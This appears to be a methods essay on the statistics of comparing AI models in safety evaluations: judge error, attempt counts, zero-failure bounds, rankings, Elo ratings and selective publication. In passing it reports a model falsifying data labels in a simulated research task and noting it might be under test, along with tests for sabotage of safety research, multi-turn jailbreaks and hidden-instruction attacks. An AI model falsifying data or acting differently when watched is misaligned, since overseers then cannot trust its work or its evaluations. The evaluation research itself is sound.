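The improvement is 80 times as large for mild misbehaviour as for serious misbehaviour when measured by the risk difference, but it is larger for serious misbehaviour when measured by the risk ratio. OpenAI used the relative measure in its summary, reporting that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags. It could also have reported that Astra received 7 fewer serious flags per 10,000 tasks. The ratio is uncertain because there were so few serious flags, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.2 if the two counts are treated as independent.

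The monitor flagged only 0.063% of Astra's tasks as serious, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.063% of Astra's harmless tasks, and its specificity on them must be about 0.9994 or better. A false-alarm rate within this limit could still cause a large error. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.03% of harmless tasks, about 16 of the flags for each model would be false, and Sol's real failures would outnumber Astra's by more than three to one. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate for severity 3, but it says that severity 4 has only ever come up as a false positive or in artificial tests of the monitor, so false alarms at high severity do happen.

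### At least one failure in K attempts

An attacker whose request is refused can try again. For this reason, evaluators often give a model K attempts at each scenario and count it as a failure if any of them goes wrong. OpenAI does this in its tests of multi-turn jailbreaks, which are conversations designed to talk a model out of its safety training, and counts a success only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, then

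chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^K

This makes both rare failures and false alarms visible. Suppose model A fails on 0.5% of attempts and model B on 0.05%, the judge again has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, and its errors are independent across attempts.

| Attempts (K) | A, true | B, true | A, recorded | B, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
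| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 39% | 5% | 77% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% | 100% | 100% |

With 100 attempts, the true rates of 39% and 5% are recorded as 77% and 65%. The risk ratio drops from 8.1 to 1.2, and this time the risk difference also falls, from 34 percentage points to 12. A model that never failed would have a recorded rate of 63%, because the judge could wrongly flag any of the 100 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, the recorded rates of both models are nearly 100%.

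This is the worst case for a given rate of false alarms because it assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If false alarms cluster on particular scenarios, as the errors of Zhu's judge clustered on a few checklist lines, extra attempts falsely flag fewer additional scenarios. In the extreme case where 1% of scenarios always set off a false alarm and the others never do, false alarms would add at most 1 percentage point to either rate, however large K is.

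The choice of K changes the effect size even with a perfect judge. In the columns of true rates, A fails 10 times as often as B with one attempt, 8 times as often with 100 and 2.5 times as often with 1,000. A developer who wanted two models to look alike could choose a K so large that both almost always fail, or so small that neither fails at all.

A published success rate for K attempts can't be converted back into a rate for one attempt. OpenAI reports tests in which Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, used 1,810 attacks with hidden instructions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, a risk ratio of 3.2. If every attempt in every scenario were equally likely to succeed, this would imply 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt. If some attacks always worked and the rest never did, the rates per attempt would also be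 27.0% and 8.5%. The difference matters for security because a developer can fix a small number of attacks that always work, while an attack that works once in 50 tries is hard even to find.

### Zero observed failures

When neither model fails, the risk difference is zero and the ratios are undefined. This doesn't show that the models are equally safe. A model with a true failure rate of p completes n independent scenarios without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1%, this probability falls below 5% once n reaches 299. An evaluator who sees no failures in 299 scenarios can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of 1% or more. For larger tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 scenarios without a failure rule out rates above about 0.1%.

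In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the same arithmetic, which goes back to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, to calculate how far a result with no failures should change someone's mind. The calculation compares a higher failure rate with one half as large. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, finding no failures on 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests) multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 43% chance.

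One observed failure can even count in a model's favour. At a failure rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so a single failure favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%. When the rates are low enough that the evaluator expects no failures, one failure is evidence for the higher rate. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure would shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

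Kaur concludes that benchmarks are adequate for common harms but that evidence about the rarest harms has to come from elsewhere. The arithmetic is sound if the trials are roughly independent, but 520 variations on a few themes contain less information than 520 unrelated prompts. The limit also depends on the testing method. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a skilled attack would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attack raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of nine.

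OpenAI reports a test in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. At the original rate there would have been about 34 cases, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. A test with 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of finding no falsification even without the explanation. Apollo still cautions against reading much into Astra's low rates, because the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

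This caution applies to many tests that find no failures in a language model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that make a model a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and look for attempts to sabotage safety research. It also measures whether models can distinguish such tests from real use. OpenAI says that AISI found no unprompted sabotage by Astra. More runs would tighten the upper limit on the rate of sabotage in the simulation, but they can't show what a model would do when it believes the situation is real.

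A result of zero failures also depends on the judge. A judge with a specificity of 0.99 would raise about three false alarms on average over 300 harmless responses, and would have only a 5% chance of raising none. If it flags nothing, it may be more accurate than the evaluator thought, or it may be too lenient to flag real failures. Testing the judge on known harmful responses would distinguish between these explanations.

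### Averages of the worst outcomes

A failure rate treats all failures as equal. In the earlier example, model E scores 20 on 10% of scenarios and model F scores 100 on 2%. Both score 0 on the rest, so their averages are equal. E fails more often than F if any score above 0 counts as a failure, but never fails if only scores above 50 count.

For this situation, financial risk managers use tail value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes. The evaluator picks a share, such as 5%, and averages each model's scores over its own worst 5% of scenarios. For F, the worst 5% consists of the 2% of scenarios with a score of 100 and another 3% with a score of 0, so the average is 40.

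| Share of scenarios | Model E, average | Model F, average |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 20 | 100 |
| Worst 5% | 20 | 40 |
| Worst 10% | 20 | 20 |
| All | 2 | 2 |

F's average is at least as high as E's whatever share the evaluator picks, and much higher for small shares. Economists call this second-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who thinks harm gets disproportionately worse as scores rise (for instance, that one score of 100 is worse than five scores of 20) should therefore prefer E. First-order dominance is stricter, requiring one model to be at least as good at every percentile. Neither model achieves it here, because E scores 20 and F scores 0 at the 95th percentile, but at the 99th E still scores 20 and F scores 100.

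Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) applied both kinds of dominance to language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. They combined eight automatic measures of quality into one score for each response, using 5,000 samples. One model, Flan-T5, ranked sixth by its average win rate against the other models, but close to last by either kind of dominance. The win rate, which is the usual basis for ranking, did not reflect how bad the model's worst responses were. The prompts were general instructions and not dangerous requests, so the study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence of risk.

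Dominance often can't rank two models, because one may have the worse top 1% and the other the worse top 10%. Nitsure and colleagues instead measure how far each pair of models departs from dominance. This always produces a ranking, but it brings back some of the compromise that dominance was supposed to avoid.

Tail averages also need a lot of data. The worst 1% of 200 scenarios is two responses.

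Measurement noise makes tails look worse than they are, since the highest recorded scores tend to be those that noise has pushed up. In GRADED, the average of model A's worst 20% is 83 with true scores and 90 with recorded ones. Model B's average rises from 73 to 80, so the gap remains 10 points as long as both models' scores are equally noisy.

Occasional gross errors are more damaging. Suppose the judge gives a score of 100 to 1% of the responses that deserve a 0. In E's results, these errors make up most of the worst 1% and raise the average of that 1% from 20 to 92. F's average is already 100, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 8. These errors are easy to check for, because a person only has to read the few responses with the highest scores.

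## Ranks, win rates and ratings across many models

Comparing every pair of ten models gives 45 effect sizes, which is more than most readers want. Evaluators who compare many models therefore usually publish one number per model. This can be its rank, its average rank over several evaluations, its win rate against other models, or a rating calculated from those wins.

### Ranks and average ranks

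*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) defines a model's rank as one plus the number of models that do strictly better, so two models tied for first both have rank 1. Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. Suppose three models average 45.0, 45.1 and 65.1 on a judge's misbehaviour scale. Their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, even though the second model is 0.1 points worse than the first and the third is 20 points worse than the second.

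Evaluators often average a model's ranks across several evaluations. This works even if one evaluation grades deception from 1 to 7 and another reports a failure rate, because ranks need no common scale. But the average ignores how far apart the models' scores are. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) points out that averaging treats the gap between first and fifth like the gap between 21st and 25th.

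Average ranks also depend on which other models are included. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example with 20 datasets. Algorithm A scores 50 on ten of them and 80 on the other ten, and B does the reverse, so their average ranks are equal. Adding three more algorithms gives A an average rank of 2 and B an average rank of 3.5, where 5 is best. This happens because all three rank between A and B on the datasets where B wins, which puts B four places ahead, but none rank between them where A wins, so A is only one place ahead.

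A developer could exploit this by entering weaker versions of its own model, a trick that *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) also demonstrates. Suppose models A and B each win half the evaluations, and A's developer adds three slightly worse copies of A. When A wins, the copies take places 2 to 4 and push B down to fifth. When B wins, A is still second. A's average rank is now 1.5 and B's is 3.

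The usual significance test for average ranks has the same weakness. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, a test that used only the results for A and B detected the difference between them 94% of the time. When the comparison included three much better algorithms, the test based on average ranks detected that difference less than 5% of the time.

A ranking is still the right output when the decision depends only on order, as when a team has time to examine just two of ten models by hand and needs to know which two look worst. A ranking is also reasonable when the evaluations share no scale or when nobody trusts the distances between a judge's scores, but it can't show whether the safest model is safe enough.

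### Win rates and ratings

A judge can compare two models' responses to the same scenario and pick the safer one, instead of scoring each response separately. Model A's win rate against B is the share of scenarios on which the judge picks A, with ties counted as half. The judge doesn't need a scale, but the verdict can't show that both responses are bad, as Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, and this information is important for safety.

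Some leaderboards compare every model with the same reference model. Others vary the opponents, including Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that averaging win rates is misleading when opponents vary, because a win over a weak model counts as much as a win over a strong one.

The Bradley–Terry model solves this by giving each model a strength, s, and choosing the strengths that best fit all the results together:

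P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the scale of Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings. Solving for the gap gives the conversion from a win rate p:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

On the Elo scale, a win rate of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, or a gap of 191 points. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of 0.91. Elo's original method updates ratings after every game. Chatbot Arena at first reported ratings computed this way and later switched to Bradley–Terry, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

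The rating model assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 9 to 1. This assumption may be false, and no set of ratings can represent a cycle in which each AI model tends to beat the next.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. *ArtifactArena* (2026), for example, sets its average rating to 1,000 by convention, so a rating of 1,200 there can't be compared with 1,200 on another leaderboard. Readers also need to know the scale to interpret a difference. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses e instead of 10 in its formula, so a difference of 400 points means a win rate of only 0.73.

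Win rates and ratings also depend on how ties are treated. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) counted ties in 20.4% of nearly 1.4 million Chatbot Arena votes. If A wins 60 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 20, its win rate is 0.70 with ties counted as half a win and 0.75 with ties left out. The corresponding rating gaps are 147 and 191 points.

### How wrong verdicts shrink a rating gap

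Suppose that A truly deserves to win a share p of the comparisons, and that the judge flips each verdict with probability ε. The judge then records a win for A in two situations:

- A deserved to win and the judge got it right: p × (1 − ε)
- A deserved to lose and the judge got it wrong: (1 − p) × ε

Adding them gives

recorded win rate = p(1 − 2ε) + ε

This is the formula for failure rates with the judge's sensitivity and specificity both set to 1 − ε. With p = 0.75 and ε = 0.10, the recorded win rate is 0.70, and the rating gap falls from 191 to 147 points. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models a judge that sometimes picks the winner at random, which leads to the same result. Picking at random in 20% of comparisons is equivalent to flipping 10% of verdicts, since half the random picks are right.

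Large gaps shrink the most. With ε = 0.10:

| True win rate | Recorded win rate | True rating gap | Recorded rating gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 35 | 28 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 191 | 147 | 23% |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 382 | 263 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 798 | 367 | 54% |

Even a model that should win every comparison would have a recorded win rate of 0.90 with this judge, so the recorded rating gap between two models can't exceed 382 points, apart from sampling error.

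If the errors are independent, taking the majority of three verdicts would reduce ε from 0.10 to 0.028 and raise the recorded gap from 147 to 178 points. Averaging repeated verdicts doesn't help, because the average verdict is wrong by the same amount.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often language models used as judges contradict themselves. Four commercial models compared answers from ten models, including two of the judges, with a reference model's answers. They judged each pair of answers ten times, at settings meant to make their output repeatable. Two runs disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons in one benchmark for Claude Haiku 4.5, the most consistent judge, and on 9.7% in another for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least consistent.

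If every verdict has the same chance ε of flipping, two runs disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 9.7% therefore implies an ε of about 0.05, which would reduce a gap of 191 points to 168. This ε is a lower limit on the judge's error rate, because comparing runs doesn't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time.

Real judges' flips aren't spread evenly across comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on only 12.5% of Arena-Hard benchmark comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These comparisons are probably close calls. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that flips between closely matched responses are expected, while a flip between very unequal ones is strong evidence of judge error. If a judge rarely errs when one response is clearly worse, the last rows of the table exaggerate the loss.

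### When models swap places

Noise also changes the order of models that are close together. Suppose five models each take the same 200 scenarios once, with the measurement noise from GRADED. Each model's average has a chance error of 1.06 points, and the difference between two averages has a chance error of 1.5 points. The table gives the chance that the right model ends up in each place, first with evenly spaced models and then with the second model moved close to the leader. Lower averages are better.

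| Place | True average, even spacing | Right model in this place | True average, close leaders | Right model in this place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 91% | 40 | 63% |
| 2 | 42 | 82% | 40.5 | 62% |
| 3 | 44 | 82% | 44 | 89% |
| 4 | 46 | 82% | 46 | 82% |
| 5 | 48 | 91% | 48 | 91% |

When the models' scores are evenly spaced, the top and bottom ranks are the most stable because those models have only one neighbour to swap with. When the top models' scores are close, the first two ranks become the least stable. If all five models were equally good, each would come first in a fifth of evaluations.

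*Modeling the variability of rankings* (Hall and Miller, 2010) explains that the top of a ranking is often stable in practice because extreme scores tend to be more spread out than those in the middle. In one university ranking, Harvard came first every year from 2005 to 2008, while New York University placed 56th, 43rd, 49th and 40th.

Results for AI models vary in the same way. On a knowledge test with 899 questions, *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) found that the leader stayed first in 94% of random samples half that size. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) resampled the tasks and estimated each entry's chance of coming first. The two leaders had chances of 30.5% and 29.0%, and the third entry had 26.4%. Each resample contained only 268 tasks, so these figures probably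 overstate how unstable the full test is.

Those two studies measured sampling error, since they changed the questions and kept the recorded results. Ayyagari separated sampling error from the judge's noise. In repeated runs on the same prompts, each judge always put the same model first. But with Gemini as the judge, six of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the Arena-Hard ranking were too small to resolve, and six would still have been unresolved if the judge had been perfectly consistent. Using more prompts would therefore improve that ranking more than rerunning the judge.

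### Rank correlations

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 (identical) to −1 (exactly reversed). Kendall's tau counts pairs of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties, it equals

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

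where n is the number of models. If two neighbours among five models swap places, one of the ten pairs is reversed, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and rho is 0.9. If the first and last models swap, tau is −0.4 and rho is −0.6. Rho reacts more strongly to large moves because it squares them.

Noise lowers both rank correlations below 1 when evaluators repeat an evaluation. Ayyagari found an average tau of 0.90 to 0.98 between runs of the same judge on Arena-Hard, but only 0.42 to 0.87 between different judges. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a tau of 0.64, which means they ranked about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Part of this disagreement may come from a length limit that cut off some answers, because the judges may have treated those answers differently.

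Two evaluations can have a high rank correlation even when the top of the ranking is unreliable. In the example with five models, moving the second model close to the leader lowers the average tau between two evaluations only from 0.86 to 0.83, but the best model's chance of coming first drops from 91% to 63%. Adding easy comparisons raises tau. If two neighbours among five models swap places, tau is 0.80. With five much worse models added whose order never changes, the same swap gives a tau of 0.96.

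### Testing many pairs

Every pair of models compared is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models, which make six pairs. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, at least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulated evaluations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of pairs, lowered this to 4%. Holm's correction gives the same protection but relaxes the threshold after each significant result, so it can detect more differences.

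Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five were significant before correction and three after it, by either method:

| Better model | Worse model | Places apart | Gap in points | p-value | Survives correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 5 | 5.3 | < 0.001 | Yes |
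| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | Yi-6B | 4 | 3.8 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3 | 3.7 | 0.009 | No |
| Yi-6B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.010 | No |

All the differences that remained significant after correction are between models at least four places apart in the ranking. No model differed significantly from its neighbour, even before correction. The third result is also fragile, because another valid analysis of the same data gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 for 15 pairs.

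The p-values in the table come from paired tests, which compare the models question by question. The benefit of pairing appears after the Bonferroni correction. Before correction, unpaired tests also found five significant pairs, but at the Bonferroni threshold they would leave only the first pair, based on the study's published standard errors.

### Strict and lenient judges

Some judges are stricter than others. This usually doesn't change the ranking if one judge grades every model, but it can if different judges grade different models. If a judge that adds 10 points to every score graded only model B in GRADED, B's average would rise from 45 to 55, the same as A's.

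Katoch and colleagues propose correcting for this with a many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing that treats severity as one of several influences on a score:

ln(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold_k

Each model has an ability, each scenario a difficulty and each judge a severity. Each step on the scale can have its own threshold, so the steps don't have to be the same size. Estimating severity requires overlap, such as several judges grading the same responses.

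In a head-to-head comparison, the judge's severity applies to both responses and cancels out. Other biases don't cancel, so Katoch and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry formula with terms for the order of the responses and for a judge's preference for certain models. They applied the two methods together to results from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4. Kendall's tau between the uncorrected and corrected rankings was 0.80, so the correction reversed the order of about one pair of models in ten.

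The paper reports no estimate of severity. It estimates GPT-4's preference for models from its own developer at 0.411, or 71 Elo points, but gives no confidence interval. With a preference of this size, GPT-4 would pick such a model over an equally good rival 60% of the time. The paper treats the effect of response order as confirmed, but the confidence interval it gives, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The plus sign is probably a misprint, since −0.076 would put the published estimate of −0.165 in the middle of the interval.

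The direction of the corrections is a more serious problem. According to the paper, models from the judge's own developer moved up the most, but removing favouritism should have moved them down. The tau of 0.80 is therefore evidence that the correction changes the ranking, but not that the new ranking is more accurate.

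## When noise exaggerates or reverses a difference

Noise can exaggerate or reverse a difference as well as shrink it, so a recorded gap is not always a minimum. Researchers do argue that the true gap is probably larger, but this argument relies on conditions that safety evaluations often fail to meet.

Noise in graded scores can be relied on to shrink a difference only if it averages zero at every level of misbehaviour and behaves the same way for both models. Errors in yes/no flags can't average zero, so the judge must instead do better than chance and have the same sensitivity and specificity for both models. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* gives a similar rule for medical trials and adds that the errors must be independent of other errors. The result must also be reported whichever way it turned out. Even then, noise shrinks effects only on average.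 *We need to talk about reliability* points out that noise also makes standardised effects vary more from study to study, so a small test can overshoot the true value.

### Errors that depend on the response

A scale with a floor compresses differences, but a judge can also stretch them. Suppose the judge in GRADED avoids the middle of the scale and on average places every response 1.5 times as far from 50 as it should. The averages of 55 and 45 become 57.5 and 42.5, so the gap grows from 10 points to 15. The recorded d rises only from 0.40 to 0.45, because the judge also stretches the differences between scenarios. The raw gap is now 50% too large, while d is still below its true value of 0.50.

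Errors of this kind can even create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose that neither model ever misbehaves seriously, but A misbehaves mildly on 20% of scenarios and B on 10%. If the judge mistakes 1% of each model's mild cases for serious ones, it will record serious misbehaviour on 0.2% of A's scenarios and 0.1% of B's. A then appears to misbehave seriously twice as often as B.

This could matter for OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agent, where GPT-5.6 Sol had 1.4 times as many mild flags as Astra and 2.1 times as many serious ones. If all the serious flags were mild cases that the monitor had overrated at the same rate for both models, the ratio of serious flags should also be about 1.4. That is at the lower end of the 95% interval for this ratio, so this explanation is unlikely but hard to exclude.

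### Judges that err differently for each model

The judge's error rates can differ between models for other reasons too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets a model to misbehave. Their formula for the recorded rate is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

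where α is the true rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the judge's sensitivity and FPR (the false positive rate) is 1 minus its specificity. This is the formula for FLAGGED in different notation, but each model now has its own TPR and FPR.

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. The recorded rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply the following counts per 100 responses:

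| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful and flagged | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless but flagged | 8 | 15 |
| All flags | 46 | 60 |
| Judge's mistakes | 20 | 20 |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each model, but most of those on A are missed failures and most of those on B are false alarms. A report that gave only the judge's accuracy for each model would make the comparison look fair.

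Differential error can also reverse a real difference. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a company can release a change to an AI product on the strength of an evaluation, without first trying it on users. In one example, the new version truly does 65% of tasks well and the old one 63%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good outputs but only 87% of the new version's, and it correctly rejects 95% of the bad outputs from both. (Sensitivity here is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, because the evaluation counts successes.) With A as the new version and B as the old one, the general formula is

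recorded difference = (sens_B + spec_B − 1) × true difference + (sens_A − sens_B) × rate_A − (spec_A − spec_B) × (1 − rate_A)

The first term is the familiar shrinkage, from a true gain of 2.0 points to 1.7. The second is −0.03 × 65 = −1.95, and the third is zero. They sum to an apparent loss of 0.25 points, and adding tasks would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

A difference in sensitivity distorts the comparison so much here because sensitivity applies to the 65% of outputs that are good. In a safety evaluation, sensitivity applies to harmful responses, which are usually a minority, so a difference in specificity distorts the comparison more. To erase the recorded gap in FLAGGED, the judge's sensitivity for model A would have to fall from 0.90 to below 0.48, or its specificity for model B from 0.95 to about 0.86.

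When failures are rare, a small difference in the judge's specificity between two models can reverse which one looks safer. Suppose that model A truly fails on 1% of scenarios and model B on 0.1%, and that the judge catches 90% of both models' failures. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of A's harmless responses and 2% of B's, the recorded failure rates are 1.9% for A and 2.1% for B, so A looks slightly safer even though it fails ten times as often.

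Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* also suggest that sensitivity matters less for rare outcomes. With perfect specificity, a five-point difference in sensitivity between vaccinated and unvaccinated people raised the odds ratio by 9% or lowered it by 4%, depending on which group had higher sensitivity. When specificity was 0.99, false alarms moved the odds ratio toward 1 in every scenario, whichever group had higher sensitivity.

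### Why a judge's errors differ

Chouldechova and colleagues collect several reasons from earlier studies why a judge's error rates may differ between models. Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for harmful behaviour, an error they rarely made with other models. Another study found that recorded success rates fell as responses got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues think this may be because the judge's error rates vary with length. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a model may format its refusals differently from its other answers, and that judges react to these differences in style.

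Judges may also favour models from their own family. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe, so the gap between the two models was 14 points with the Gemini judge and 22 with GPT-4o. This is fairly weak evidence of favouritism, because the check covered only 150 responses and GPT-4o may have been the judge that was wrong.

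*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found an apparent preference for the judge's own model family that disappeared after the analysis accounted for the type of fault. The judges in that study therefore didn't show favouritism, but a comparison between models can be unfair without it. If most of one model's failures are of a type that the judge tends to miss, the judge's sensitivity is lower for that model.

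Two recorded rates can also differ because the evaluators allowed different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, a request in effect counted as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second method's rate was based on one response per request.

### Noise shared by all the scenarios

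Testing more scenarios averages out noise only if the noise is independent across scenarios. The wording of the judge's instructions affects every score at once, as does a wrong setting in a single run of the evaluation.

If a wording makes the judge stricter, the effect cancels if the evaluators use that wording for both models, but not if they graded model A with one wording last year and model B with another this year. This kind of noise is as likely to exaggerate a raw difference as to shrink it.

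Even with identical instructions, a wording may affect one model's scores more than the other's. Suppose that the resulting shift in the gap varies from wording to wording with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the evaluators use only one wording. Their usual 95% interval ignores this variation, so it contains the true gap less often than it should:

| Scenarios per model | Half-width of the usual 95% interval | How often it contains the true gap |
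|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.9 points | 79% |
| 2,000 | 1.5 points | 38% |
| 20,000 | 0.5 points | 13% |

Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) show the same pattern, and the intervals become less trustworthy as the test gets longer. Using several wordings would reduce the problem.

Asking the same judge to rate an answer again helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models check each answer in a benchmark ten times. Because a model tended to repeat its mistakes on the same answer, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones. Even for the model whose errors were least correlated, unlimited ratings would have been equivalent to only about two independent ones.

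People can also choose instructions that produce the result they want. *Hidden Measurement Error* cites a reanalysis by Baumann and colleagues of studies that used language models to label data. Someone who deliberately chose the model and prompt could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

### Gaps that passed a significance test

Publishing only statistically significant results can exaggerate a difference even when nobody has manipulated anything. Suppose a laboratory tests the models in GRADED on 20 separate scenarios each and publishes the gap only if it is significant. The standard error is 7.9 points, so the laboratory would publish only a gap of about 15.5 points or more. The true gap is 10 points, so it would never publish an accurate result.

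The table compares this laboratory with one that has no measurement noise but the same publication rule. The calculation treats the standard deviations as known.

| | With the noise in GRADED | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a significant result | 24% | 35% |
| Average significant gap (true gap: 10 points) | 20 points | 17 points |
| The same gap in standard deviations (true d: 0.50) | 0.81 | 0.83 |

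With 200 scenarios per model, nearly every result would be significant, and the average published gap would be 10.1 points even with the noise. Statisticians call the exaggeration in small tests the winner's curse. Its size depends on power, the chance of a significant result. At 13% power, significant estimates are about 2.9 times too large on average, according to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020).

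At very low power, some significant results point the wrong way. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a calculation by Gelman and Carlin for a study with 6% power, in which significant estimates were 9.7 times too large and 24% of them had the wrong sign. A safety test could easily have power this low. A test with 20 scenarios per model would have about 6% power if the true gap in GRADED were 2 points instead of 10.

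Stricter significance thresholds make the exaggeration worse. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) notes that corrections for multiple comparisons lower power. The three gaps that remained significant after correction in Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models are therefore probably overestimates, even though they are the least likely to be flukes.

### The dispute over Loken and Gelman

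A significant result from a noisy study is more likely to be an overestimate and can even be in the wrong direction, as Andrew Gelman (2017) explained in an interview about *Measurement error and the replication crisis* (2017). In that article, Eric Loken and Gelman argued against assuming that a significant effect found with a noisy instrument would have been even larger with a better one. They compared this assumption to concluding that a friend who ran a mile in five minutes with a heavy backpack would have been faster without it. That conclusion is natural for the runner, but the same logic fails for a small study that someone reports because it was significant.

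Loken and Gelman supported their argument with a simulation using a true correlation of 0.15. They reported that in small samples, more than half of the significant estimates could be larger with added measurement error than without it. For *Deconstructing ‘Measurement error and the replication crisis’*, Haslbeck asked them for their code and found that they had plotted the results without selecting for significance. Loken and Gelman confirmed that their claim applied only after such selection. Haslbeck showed that without this selection, measurement error moves the average estimate toward zero at every sample size.

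The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reran the simulation in *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis*. The noisy measure gave the larger correlation 59% of the time, but only because he had selected cases where the noisy measure was significant. He then simulated two laboratories that used measures with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and each published only its own significant results. The laboratory with the more reliable measure had the larger correlation in about half of the comparisons (51%).

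The results for GRADED support Schimmack's complaint that Loken and Gelman didn't separate raw from standardised effects. When only significant results are published, noise increases the published raw gap from 17 points to 20 but doesn't increase the published d, because a raw gap must be bigger to reach significance on a noisier test.

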